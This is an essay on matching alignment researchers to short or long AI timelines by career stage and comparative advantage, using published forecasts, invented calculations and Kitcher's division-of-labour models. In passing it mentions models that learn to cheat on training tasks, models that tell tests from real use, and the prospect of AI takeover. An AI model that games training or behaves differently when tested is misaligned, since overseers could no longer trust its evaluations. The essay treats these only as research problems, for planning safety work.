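# Matching alignment researchers to short and long AI timelines by career stage and comparative advantage

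## The proposal to assign different researchers to early and late AI

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and to keep them doing so as they become more capable. Some of it helps within weeks, and some takes a decade to produce results. Nobody knows when AI will transform the world, so researchers have to choose projects without knowing how much time they have. One proposal is to divide the work according to when people can contribute. Those who can contribute now would work on the problems that matter if transformative AI comes early. Students, academics and others with long horizons would take projects that will be useful only if it comes late.

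A safety researcher at a frontier AI company (one that trains the most capable models) and a first-year university student might both put the chance of transformative AI within three years at one in four. The researcher can test a model this month and get a flaw fixed before release. The student may still be at university if transformative AI arrives within three years. They agree on the forecast but differ in how much they could do in that time, so arguing about the date will not settle what either should do.

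### Terms and examples

*Transformative AI* means AI capable enough to change civilisation. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives examples: AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or AI that has doubled the rate of technological progress. These could come years apart, and none has a clear starting point. Ord still uses the threshold as a deadline, because plans that come to fruition after it are likely to be badly disrupted.

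A *timeline* is a probability distribution over the date when transformative AI arrives, and a "short" or "long" timeline is an early or late date within it. *Payoff delay* is the time between starting a project or a course of training and its first useful effect. *Leverage* is how much good an effort does if a particular timeline is correct, before weighting by probability. A project that does ten units of good if AI arrives in 2028, and none otherwise, has a leverage of ten in that timeline. If there is a 20% chance that AI arrives in 2028, the project's expected value is two units. The project is also a *timeline bet*, a choice of work whose value depends heavily on whether AI arrives early or late.

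Short-timeline work can help within about three years. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes two problems that call for it. First, cheating is sometimes the best way for a model to score well on a training task, so the training teaches it to cheat. Second, models can often tell a test from real use, which makes good behaviour on the test hard to interpret. One researcher might find and repair the faulty training tasks, and another might build tests that models don't recognise as tests. Either project could improve the next model a company releases.

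Long-timeline work, such as foundational theory, needs five years or more. Clark's own arithmetic shows why someone might want such theory. Suppose each AI system trains its successor, and the method for keeping the successor aligned is 99.9% accurate. Accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and about 60% after 500. Repairing one model at a time does not stop that decline. A theoretical reason to expect the method to hold for smarter systems might, but finding one could take many years. Building a research field is another example of long-timeline work. Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to found a field called "AI governance", a phrase Ord did not understand. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for their time. A new branch of alignment theory would presumably grow at a similar pace.

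### The proposal in its holders' terms

Oscar Delaney's *What timelines to act on* (2026) distinguishes how likely different timelines are from how much impact people can have in each. Likelihood has received far more attention. On impact, several of Delaney's considerations apply to everyone. Few people work on AI safety today, so each has more impact if AI comes early. The near future is also easier to predict and plan for. And people who prepare for early AI can change course if it doesn't arrive, while people who prepared for late AI can't get the time back. Politics may favor planning for later AI, since a US administration that won't listen to arguments for regulation will eventually be replaced. Delaney finds the case for early dates a bit stronger overall and suggests planning around the 30th percentile, the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that AI has arrived.

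Delaney also considers how people differ in career stage and in the work that suits them. Junior people will be far more influential in ten years than now, and some people are best suited to serial work, whose steps must be done in order and can't be sped up by adding staff. Delaney therefore proposes a division of labour instead of one rule for the whole community. Staff at frontier developers and people in key government roles should concentrate on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, "even if their credence over timelines is the same."

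Benjamin Todd reaches a similar conclusion in his career advice. In an interview recorded in May 2026 for 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation he co-founded, he described three scenarios. In the fastest, companies automate AI research within a couple of years, and general-purpose AI follows around 2028 to 2030. In the middle one, bottlenecks delay the automation of AI research until the early 2030s. In the slowest, progress stalls for perhaps several decades. A student starting college now might not graduate before the fastest scenario happens, while someone who has spent ten years rising through government may be 10 or even 100 times more able to help than a fresh graduate. Todd therefore suggests that younger people lean towards the middle scenario, and that established people, who have less left to gain from building skills and contacts, can concentrate on the fastest.

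Todd places the best year to aim for where a person's rising ability to help crosses the falling leverage of work on AI. This is roughly right, but if impact is ability multiplied by leverage, it peaks when ability is growing by the same percentage each year as leverage is shrinking. People with the same forecasts for AI can therefore have different best years. A graduate whose ability will grow tenfold over ten years gains about 26% a year, and one whose ability will grow a hundredfold gains about 58%. Either graduate should aim later for as long as leverage, multiplied by the chance that AI has not yet arrived, is falling more slowly than their ability is growing. A senior researcher whose ability grows by 3% a year has probably passed the peak already.

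In Ord's version of the proposal, as Wiblin (2026) summarises it in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, governments and the safety community should make sure that somebody is working on each plausible timeframe, so that no individual has to hedge against all of them. People placed to achieve something now should carry on. People with a rare chance to build an institution, or to gain real influence over a decade, should not give it up because AI might come first. Ord sorts people by opportunity, whereas Delaney's examples sort them by job and age, so the two can place the same person differently. A second-year doctoral student who already finds serious flaws in deployed models belongs with the short-timeline workers on Ord's criterion, whatever their age.

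The proposal can help a given person decide which way to lean, but a funder cannot use it to work out how many more people each side needs without knowing how effort is currently divided. Delaney remarks that it would be interesting to analyse how much of the safety community's effort goes to each timeline. Ord suspects that the community already leans too far towards early AI and that governments lean towards it too little, but concedes that the full portfolio is hard to know.

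### What the forecasts look like

The proposal is useful mainly because the arrival date of transformative AI is so uncertain. Ord's median is 2038, and his 80% interval, which excludes the earliest and latest 10% of the probability, runs from 3 to 100 years. He puts the chance of arrival within five years at about one in five, which is why he thinks a project that takes five years to yield benefits keeps most of its value.

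Ord's main example is the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027* and well known for expecting AI soon. In March 2026, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely single year for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, later than the most likely year because his distribution has a long tail of late dates. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord also divides the forecast by US presidential term, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would therefore have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

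Close colleagues' forecasts can differ as much as those of rival camps. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead published separate forecasts for an "automated coder", an AI so good that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. They assumed that development goes as fast as technically feasible. This milestone is earlier and narrower than Ord's, so the rows below are more useful for comparing the widths of the forecasts than their dates.

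| Forecaster, 2026 | Event | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, March | Transformative AI | about 2029 | 2038 | about 2126 |
| Kokotajlo, March | AI equal to top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2027 | 2030 | after 2050 |
| Kokotajlo, August | Automated coder | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead, August | Automated coder | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
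| Lifland, August | Automated coder | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These estimates moved quickly during 2026, mostly toward earlier dates. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August his median was November 2027. In May, Clark gave at least a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. His case rests on the length of the tasks that AI can complete half the time. Measured by how long a skilled person would need, that length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours by early 2026. Much of an AI researcher's day goes to tasks that take a few hours, such as cleaning data and launching experiments. Clark was less sure that AI could supply original ideas, though he doubted that automating the field would require many.

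In autumn, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found nearly all of them too slow. Superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting geopolitical events, were the furthest off, and only company leaders erred towards optimism, though slightly. Todd had himself predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026; it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054; OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. There is therefore firm evidence that forecasters have underestimated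 what AI can do, but it offers little insight into how fast AI changes the world, which is part of what Ord is forecasting.

The newest forecast is the most drastic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all judged that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive during 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Their biggest reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration comes from AI itself. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of an AI-driven speed-up of that size by November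 below 4%. The group wrote the update in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors. METR's estimate covers only one company, and METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

In an interview with Wiblin recorded in July, Ord made the case for expecting a longer wait, having kept his median at 2038. He argued that nobody knows how many further abilities AI must master after it passes the current tests, and that the recent leaps came mostly in fields like mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. He also expected a lag between intelligence and competence in senior jobs, from six months to 20 years depending on the job. Those points still have some force, but the interview predates both the September mathematics and the METR estimate, and a one-in-five chance over five years now looks low. The lag is also less reassuring for alignment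 than for employment, because an AI could become able to seize control without first being good at a job like running a law firm.

When forecasts shift towards earlier dates, short-timeline work becomes more valuable for every researcher. More researchers then belong in the short-timeline group, but some still belong in the long-timeline group as long as late arrival has a substantial probability. Even in the November forecast, the probability of arrival after 2027 is 35% to 65%.

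The meaning of "late" has also changed. Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner, who observed that before ChatGPT a "short" timeline meant 10 to 20 years and a "long" one meant no sign of human-level AI for at least 30. Many people who argue for long timelines today have 10 or 20 years in mind. A student who chooses long-timeline work in 2026 is therefore often betting that human-level AI won't arrive for about ten years.

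### What the proposal depends on

Who should do which kind of alignment work depends on how much better one researcher is than another at each kind. A company researcher may well be better than a student at every kind, including theory, and that alone would not show who should do which.

The proposal also depends on some long-term work being unable to wait. If AI is far off, there will be time to start slow projects later, so perhaps everyone should prepare for early AI first. Delaney accepts most of this reasoning but makes an exception for work such as community building, which takes years of sequential steps and cannot be rushed at the end. How much alignment research falls under this exception is an open question. Whether preparing for early AI has more leverage in general is also open, and Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor of the research group Forethought think it does not obviously have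 more.

Institutions can also prevent a researcher with a long horizon from working on a slow problem. A professor with a permanent post may still have doctoral students who need publications within three years, and a student drawn to theory may find that the only funded places are for testing current models.

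## How comparative advantage assigns researchers to timelines

A researcher choosing between plans can work out the expected impact of each. For every timeline, multiply the chance that it is the real one by the good the plan would do in it, then add up the results. Write *p(t)* for the probability of timeline *t*, and *I(plan, t)* for the plan's impact if *t* is real:

Expected impact of a plan = Σ *p(t)* × *I(plan, t)*

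The plan with the highest total is the best one for that person.

This invented example has two people and two timelines. "Early" means transformative AI arrives within three years, and "late" means any time after that. A senior researcher would achieve 10 units of good through short-timeline work if AI is early, and 12 through long-timeline work if it is late. For a graduate, the figures are 1 and 8. For simplicity, each kind of work achieves nothing if AI comes at the other time.

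If *p* is the chance of early AI, the senior researcher expects 10*p* units from short-timeline work and 12(1 − *p*) from long-timeline work. These are equal when *p* is 12/22, or about 55%. The graduate expects *p* and 8(1 − *p*), which are equal when *p* is 8/9, or about 89%. Below 55% both should do long-timeline work, and above 89% both should do short-timeline work. Between those thresholds, the senior researcher should do short-timeline work and the graduate should do long-timeline work, even if they agree on *p*. At 70%, for example, the senior researcher expects 7 units from short-timeline work and 3.6 from long-timeline work, while the graduate expects 0.7 and 2.4.

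If the units measure how far someone reduces the risk of an AI takeover, a one-point reduction may be worth more in one timeline than in another, because the future it saves may be better. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, MacAskill and Taylor estimate that a future without takeover is worth 30% to 50% more if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 than if it does so by 2027. Their main reason is that a fast, early transition makes it easier for a handful of people to seize power. If "late" means the mid-2030s, the senior's 12 becomes 15.6 to 18, and the threshold rises from 55% to between 61% and 64%. If "late" means 2045, the threshold falls below 55%, because MacAskill and Taylor value that future less than the 2027 one, expecting authoritarian governments to have more influence by then.

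### When the field needs a mix

Comparative advantage has played no part in this case so far, although people often use the term for cases like it. If impacts simply add up, the senior's choice doesn't affect the value of the graduate's, so the field gets the best total when each person follows their own best plan.

Comparing people becomes necessary when places are limited. Suppose there is one post of each kind and the chance of early AI is 40%. Both people would do more good in the long-timeline post, where the senior expects 7.2 units and the graduate 4.8. If the senior takes it, the total is 7.6, because the graduate adds only 0.4 in the other post. If the graduate takes it, the total is 8.8. The senior should therefore give way, despite being better at long-timeline work. (If early AI is less than about 31% likely, the senior should keep the long-timeline post after all. Whole posts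 cannot be split, so the right assignment depends on the size of the gap between the two people in each post as well as on their ratios.)

Diminishing returns have a similar effect even when there are plenty of posts. Suppose the value of all work on one timeline is the square root of its total output, so quadrupling the output only doubles the value. With a 40% chance of early AI, putting both people on long-timeline work is worth 0.6 × √20, or 2.68. Moving the senior researcher to short-timeline work raises the total to 0.4 × √10 + 0.6 × √8, or 2.96. With a 90% chance, keeping the graduate on long-timeline work is now better than moving both to short-timeline work, by 3.13 to 2.98. The range of forecasts in which the two should split grows from 55–89% to about 34–95%.

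The same reasoning extends to a large field by ranking researchers on their output on short-timeline work divided by their output on long-timeline work. The senior's ratio is 0.83 and the graduate's is 0.125. Short-timeline posts go to the highest-ranked people first, until moving the next person would lose more on long-timeline work than it gained on short-timeline work. The ranking shows comparative advantage and doesn't depend on the forecast. The cutoff depends on both the forecast and how much work is already under way on each side, so a student can't tell from the ranking alone which side of it they are on.

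Diminishing returns can also keep people in the wrong jobs. Suppose early AI is 55% likely, the senior does long-timeline work and the graduate does short-timeline work. Their combined work is worth 2.11. If only the senior moves, the total falls to 1.82, because nobody is left on long-timeline work. If only the graduate moves, it falls to 2.01. If they swap, it rises to 3.01, an improvement of more than 40%. They could miss this improvement if each correctly calculated their own contribution and decided not to move.

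### Kidd's procedure with the forecasts of 2026

In *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* (2023), Ryan Kidd, then co-director of the alignment research training programme MATS, turned the expected-impact sum into an exercise for newcomers. Many newcomers were coming to believe in short timelines and abandoning their other plans for projects that might produce results quickly, often without the skills to contribute much. Kidd asked them to write down their credences that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive in 2027, 2032 and 2042, and the plan they would follow if they were certain of each date. They then estimated how much each plan would lower the risk of catastrophe and multiplied that by their credence in its date. In the title, "argmax" means the option with the highest score, and the "~" is a reminder to blend plans where that makes sense.

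The credences need replacing, since 2027 is now next year. Lifland and colleagues' November forecast is at the fast end, with a 35% to 65% chance of arrival before 2028. The panel surveyed in April and May for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave much later dates. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, meaning affordable AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that happens, the experts gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039, and their median year was 2050. Multiplying by the 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so the panel puts most of its probability after Kidd's last date.

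Ord's median forecast of 2038 falls between these two. He told Wiblin that he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months but thought it less likely than not.

The table below shows the results of rerunning the procedure for the two invented researchers, using a range of years around each of Kidd's dates. The senior researcher's plans achieve 10, 11 and 12 units in their own ranges, and the graduate's achieve 1, 5 and 8. The 35% and 65% are published figures. The other percentages are guesses that fit the published forecasts, which concern slightly different events.

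| Forecast | Before 2028 | 2028–2036 | 2037 or later | Senior's best plan | Graduate's best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, high end | 65% | 25% | 10% | 2027 | 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues, low end | 35% | 45% | 20% | 2032 | 2032 |
| Ord | 5% | 40% | 55% | 2042 | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | 2% | 13% | 85% | 2042 | 2042 |

The 2027 plan is not the graduate's best choice under any forecast in the table. Even at the high end of the November forecast, the 2027 plan scores 0.65, compared with 1.25 for the 2032 plan. The senior's best plan is different in three of the four rows, so the senior has much more reason to follow the debate about dates. For the graduate, the forecast mostly affects how long a training course to start.

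The expert panel's row is the hardest to defend by December 2026. When the survey opened, AI could complete software tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% reliability. The median expert expected that length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. Todd found that over the previous 18 months, a forecaster would have done well to assume that whatever AI company leaders expected within six months would take six to 18 months.

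There is also a reason to doubt the top row. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's evidence of faster progress concerns only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines usually accept that AI research could be automated, but argue that the difficulty of collecting data in other fields would then slow AI down. METR's findings have no bearing on that argument. Other well-known forecasters have nevertheless shortened their timelines sharply. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months.

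Tadepalli's distinction also affects what a researcher should put into the sum. If AI research is automated in 2027 but the rest of the economy is not, a junior researcher who runs experiments for others may have little left to contribute, even though transformative AI has not arrived. Someone building political support for regulation could still have years of useful work ahead. A researcher therefore needs to forecast, for each plan, the event that would end that plan's usefulness.

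Kidd's procedure also simplifies the full formula by scoring each plan only in the timeline it was designed for, rather than in all of them. This can change which plan scores highest. On Ord's forecast, the graduate's 2042 plan scores 0.55 × 8, or 4.4, and the 2032 plan scores 0.40 × 5, or 2. But suppose the 2032 plan would still be worth 6 units if AI came in 2037 or later, because the graduate would by then be an experienced researcher. Its full expected impact is then 2 + 0.55 × 6, or 5.3, so it is the better choice. Kidd did suggest that risk-averse people choose a plan with some payoff in every timeline. As this example shows, such a plan can also have the highest expected impact, which makes it the right choice even for someone indifferent to risk.

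Several commenters objected to the post. One argued, and Kidd agreed, that the plan a person follows affects how accurate their estimates will be when they reconsider. Someone who imagines being certain of the date has no reason to choose a plan that would teach them about timelines or their own abilities. Frequently revisiting the plan, as Kidd advises, doesn't solve this if the plan produces little new evidence.

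In a further invented calculation, the senior gains more than the graduate from testing their talent for long-timeline work. Suppose that early and late AI are equally likely, and that neither researcher knows whether they have this talent. The senior's 12 is an even chance of 24 or nothing, and the graduate's 8 is an even chance of 16 or nothing. A short trial that revealed whether they had the talent would raise the senior's expected impact from 6 to 8.5, because a senior without it could return to valuable short-timeline work. It would raise the graduate's only from 4 to 4.25, because the graduate's short-timeline work is worth much less. These figures leave out the time and resources the trial would take, and a real graduate probably has more than two options.

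Another commenter asked how long to explore before committing, and applied a mathematical rule of spending about 37% of the available time exploring. With 15 years until AGI, that is five or six years. The commenter noted that the answer depends on when the exploring began. Counting four years of earlier software work left about three more years to explore, and counting a computer science degree as well left less than one.

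Kidd had asked readers to consider what would happen if everyone used the method. A commenter replied that if all the newcomers did doctorates, the field would produce less research in the meantime, and machine-learning researchers outside it would have less to engage with. The commenter granted that there would also be fewer poor papers, and that academic publications might attract more academics. Someone else thought that people should allow for the field's growth, since being one of 300 researchers seems more useful than being one of 1,500. If returns followed the square root used above, the 1,500th researcher would add less than half as much as the 300th.

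These objections all concern the impact figures. The procedure treats other people's choices as fixed, but in a small field they may be changing quickly, partly because others are using the same procedure.

### How far the guesses move the answer

A first-year university student published a similar calculation in 2026, comparing a fast path of sprinting into technical research with a slow path of staying at university, building foundations and perhaps helping the field to grow. The student guessed that the fast path would achieve 5 units if timelines were short and 2 if they were medium, while the slow path would achieve nothing in a short timeline and 50 units in a medium one. On these guesses, the student should choose the slow path unless short timelines are more than 91% likely.

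The arithmetic is right. The sprint is the better choice when 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) is greater than 50(1 − *p*), or when *p* exceeds 48/53. The student said that the numbers were made up and that readers should try their own. Small changes to the numbers change the threshold a lot.

| Change to the student's guesses | Sprint wins when early AI is likelier than |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| Slow path achieves 20 in a medium timeline | 78% |
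| Slow path achieves 10 in a medium timeline | 62% |
| Sprint achieves 10 in a short timeline | 83% |
| Slow path achieves 20 and sprint achieves 10 | 64% |
| Slow path achieves 2 in a short timeline | 94% |

The result depends mainly on the 50, the guess that a first-year student is least able to check. A few people build something as valuable as a new research field, but most who try don't. If the student has a one-in-five chance of achieving 50 and otherwise achieves nothing, the slow path is worth 10, and the threshold falls to 62%.

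The value of 5 units assigned to the sprint may be too low for some students. A commenter on Kidd's post said a few people had made useful contributions within their first year, though they generally had a background in machine learning or AI. Another thought would-be researchers underestimate what they could do outside research if timelines are short, such as in governance or outreach. But if "short" means before 2028, a student starting now has about a year, and 5 units would be a lot to achieve in that time.

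The slow path may also be worth more than zero in a short timeline. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that an unfinished research agenda could still be useful if AI comes early, because people could give it to AI systems to complete. Without such an agenda, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. If the slow path were worth 5 or more in a short timeline, it would beat the sprint at every probability. But this argument helps someone who already has an agenda to hand over, which three years of undergraduate courses don't usually produce.

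The student thought it would be concerning for anybody to be 91% confident about something so uncertain. A threshold of 62% or 64% is much less reassuring, because the top of the November forecast is already above it. The calculation still shows that a student can reasonably prepare for the timeline they think is less likely, but not that a particular student should, unless that student has some evidence for the figure of 50.

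### Dividing the work of a whole field

Philosophers of science have studied the closely related problem of how a scientific community should divide itself among rival approaches. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) begins with the chemists of the 1780s, who were choosing between the phlogiston theory of burning and Lavoisier's new chemistry. If an experiment at noon lowered the support for the phlogiston theory from 51% to 49%, and every chemist followed the evidence, they would all switch theories at once. Each would be acting rationally, but anyone planning for the whole community would have wanted some chemists working on each theory both before and after noon.

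If a group of researchers had the same abilities as the hypothetical senior researcher and trusted the same forecast, they would all abandon long-timeline work when that forecast moved from 54% to 56%. The matching proposal gives some protection against this because people with different abilities have different thresholds, so they switch at different times.

In Kitcher's model, a community wants to discover the structure of a molecule and has two methods. Each method's chance of success rises toward a maximum as more people work on it. In the simplest version, a method with *n* workers has a *P*(1 − e^(−*kn*)) chance of success, where *P* is the maximum and *k* measures how quickly extra workers help. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that at most one method can succeed.

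Suppose 100 chemists choose between two methods with maximum chances of success of 60% and 30%, and *k* is 0.1. If everyone picks the better method, the community succeeds 60% of the time. The best split, with about 53 people on the better method and 47 on the other, raises that to 89.4%.

Kitcher then asks whether self-interest could produce a good split. Suppose that whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win. As more people use a method, each has a smaller share of its chance of success, and some will do better by switching. In the numerical example, people stop switching when 68 are on the better method and 32 on the other. The community then has an 88.7% chance of success, so chemists who care only about the prize do almost as well as a perfect planner could.

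We can adapt the model to timelines by replacing the methods with early and late AI. *P* becomes the probability of a timeline multiplied by the chance that enough work would make AI safe in it. Kitcher's simplification that the options are mutually exclusive is more realistic here than in chemistry, where two methods might both work, because transformative AI arrives for the first time only once.

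The best split then depends heavily on *k*. Suppose *P* is four times as high for early AI as for late AI, and there are 100 researchers. If *k* is 0.1, so that ten people achieve 63% of what is possible, the field should put 57 people on early AI and 43 on late AI. If *k* is 0.02, the split should be 85 to 15. If *k* is 0.01, so that it takes all 100 people to achieve 63%, everyone should prepare for early AI.

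If the whole field is too small to make much progress on either timeline, each new researcher adds almost as much as the one before, so there is little to gain from spreading out. Someone who argues that a hundred more researchers would make little progress should therefore be less keen on a balanced mix than someone who thinks a small team could nearly solve the problem, even though a hard and neglected problem may seem to call for many approaches. This conclusion assumes that *k* is the same for both timelines, which nobody has established.

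Under the priority rule, the first scientist to make a discovery gets the credit and rivals get none, however close they were. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explains the rule as a way of allocating resources, because scientists who want credit will spread across research programmes in a pattern that benefits society. The rule works best where a second success adds little to the first, as when two laboratories find the same structure a month apart.

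Alignment research fits the assumptions of Kitcher's model poorly. The model assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer and that the prize comes after it. If an AI system behaves safely, it may be hard to tell which research was responsible or whether the system was ever dangerous. If work on early AI fails badly enough, there may be nobody left to award a prize. Researchers also get salaries, publications and reputations now, before anyone knows which timeline is correct. Those rewards can draw people towards a crowded area as easily as away from it.

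A second success can also be very valuable in safety research. If one team reports that a model doesn't deceive its users, a company should want another team to check the result before release. Romero (2017) argues in *Novelty vs. Replicability* that Kitcher and Strevens rely on strong assumptions about whether findings replicate, and that the priority rule systematically discourages scientists from checking one another's work.

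The models also assume that every scientist knows how many people are working on each project and what each project's true chance of success is. The philosophers Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon questioned both assumptions. Weisberg explains in *Division of Cognitive Labor* that even slightly weakening them changes how the models behave, so the models no longer support the conclusion about the priority rule. Both assumptions are false for alignment research, because nobody has measured how researchers are currently divided between timelines, and forecasts for the same event differ by decades.

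Many safety researchers would say they care more about preventing a catastrophe than about winning credit. Kitcher allows for such scientists, who will work on an approach they think inferior if the community needs someone to do it. But they still have to know which approaches need more people.

Someone with authority over several posts may be able to move researchers who would not move on their own. In another version of Kitcher's model, a method achieves little until it has a critical mass of workers, so no chemist has reason to leave the crowded method alone for a new one. Kitcher's solution is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. A new branch of alignment theory could face the same difficulty, and a funder who offered ten places together might succeed where ten separate volunteers would not. One person who can see both posts would also be enough to arrange a swap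 between the two researchers stuck in each other's jobs.

Forethought expects a shortage of skilled people to be the main constraint if AI comes early, because there would be too little time to train new researchers or to spend tens of billions of dollars well. With more time, funders can pay for new organisations and researchers. MacAskill and Taylor therefore think it plausible that experienced people who can do direct work now should concentrate on shorter timelines, while funders concentrate on somewhat longer ones.

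Other possible coordinators see less of the field than a large funder does. Career advisers talk mostly to people who are still choosing, and the head of a company's safety team knows one employer's needs. A large funder could start by sorting its grants by how long the work would take to become useful and asking applicants what they would do without the money. If several funders published these figures, they would have a rough count of the grant-funded part of the field, but not of company staff. Announcing a shortage carries a small risk that too many people will respond at once. Offering a fixed number of places limits that risk, because later applicants can see that the places are filled.

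## Which long-term research has to begin before the timeline is known

The main objection to giving anyone long-timeline work today is that it can wait. If AI arrives late, there will be time to start slow projects later, and if it arrives early, only work done now will help. Urgent work may also be worth more because so few people are doing it.

### The cost of putting a slow project off

If a five-year project starts three years from now instead of today, the delay matters only if AI arrives between five and eight years from now. Before then, the project would have been too late even if it had started today, and after that, it will be finished either way.

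A project's chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives depends on the *hazard rate*, the probability that transformative AI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived already. At a steady 10% a year, a five-year project has a 59% chance of finishing in time if it starts now and a 43% chance if it starts in three years. The delay therefore reduces the project's expected value by about 27%.

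In exchange, the researcher gets three years of urgent work. But urgent work will also be available later, because companies will still be releasing models that need testing, so the researcher is choosing which to do first. The table below compares doing three years of urgent work and then the five-year project with doing them in the opposite order. The urgent work counts only if AI arrives during the three years spent on it. The urgent work and the project are each worth 10 units if they count.

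| Order | Chance the urgent work counts | Chance the slow project counts | Expected units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent work first | 27% | 43% | 7.0 |
| Slow project first | 16% | 59% | 7.5 |

The slow project should come first here unless urgent work is worth at least 1.44 times as much. At a hazard rate of 30%, urgent work should come first unless the slow project is worth about five times as much. The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues implies a rate at least that high for the coming year. At 30%, the senior researcher in the earlier example, whose long-timeline work was worth 1.2 times the short-timeline work, should start with urgent work. The graduate, whose long-timeline work was worth eight times the short-timeline work, should start with the slow project at either rate.

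If the hazard rate is the same in three years, the case for postponing slow research will be as strong then as it is now, and a field that always accepted it would never start any. Waiting makes sense only if something will have changed, such as the size of the field or the quality of its tools.

### Why urgent work may be worth more

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned the point about scarce effort into a formula. Most people then expected AI to take decades, so "soon" meant within 20 years and "later" meant 20 to 70 years away. Cotton-Barratt assumed that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, even to within a factor of ten. Each doubling of effort then adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it, so an extra year of work is worth less when other people will do a lot. This gives:

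Value of work on early AI ÷ value of work on late AI = *p* × *n* × *r*

Here *p* is the probability of early AI divided by that of late AI, and *n* is how much better aimed today's work on early AI is than today's work on late AI. *r* is the total work people will have done before late AI divided by the total before early AI. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute guessed these values, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. The product is 3.3, so work on early AI came out about three times as valuable as work on late AI, even though early AI seemed less than a quarter as likely. The guesses for *r* ran from 1.4 to 30, which alone would move the product from 0.5 to 9.9.

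This calculation ignores any effect of today's work on how much people do later. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that effort attracts more effort, so a 1% increase in the work done so far remains a 1% increase permanently. The date of arrival then no longer matters, but the amount of work people have already done on each problem does. The median guess was that they had done three times as much on late AI as on early AI. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, which makes work on late AI about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early AI. Cotton-Barratt thought the correct answer was somewhere between the two models' results and concluded that work on late AI is useful mainly for the people and attention it attracts.

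A more recent estimate, in the June 2026 essay *Timelines to what?*, uses shorter periods. It starts from the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rough view of when the decisions that matter most for AI will happen. He puts about 15% of their importance before 2029, 45% from 2029 to 2036 and 40% after that. The essay then guesses that a person's work has three times as much effect before 2029 as in the middle period, and a third as much after 2036. These multipliers raise the share for the period before 2029 from 15% to 44%. They come from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question, and the essay concedes that they may be totally wrong. If the first multiplier were 1.5 instead of 3, the share would be 28%.

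Ord also thinks that how little work others are doing on a problem can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. On Ord's forecast, a five-year project such as a book loses only a fifth of its expected value to the chance that AI arrives early. Direct work on AI safety could lose more than that if delayed, because other people will be doing much more of it by then. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines.

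### Which kinds of work lose by waiting

Twelve years ago, surveyed experts thought human-level AI had an even chance of arriving by 2040. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) advised people to use the decades in between to build up skills, money and a community first, and to leave most research on specific risks until later. That advice is nearly the opposite of today's objection.

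Ord's reason for waiting was *nearsightedness*, meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone who spends ten years on one part of AI safety may find that it was the wrong part, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

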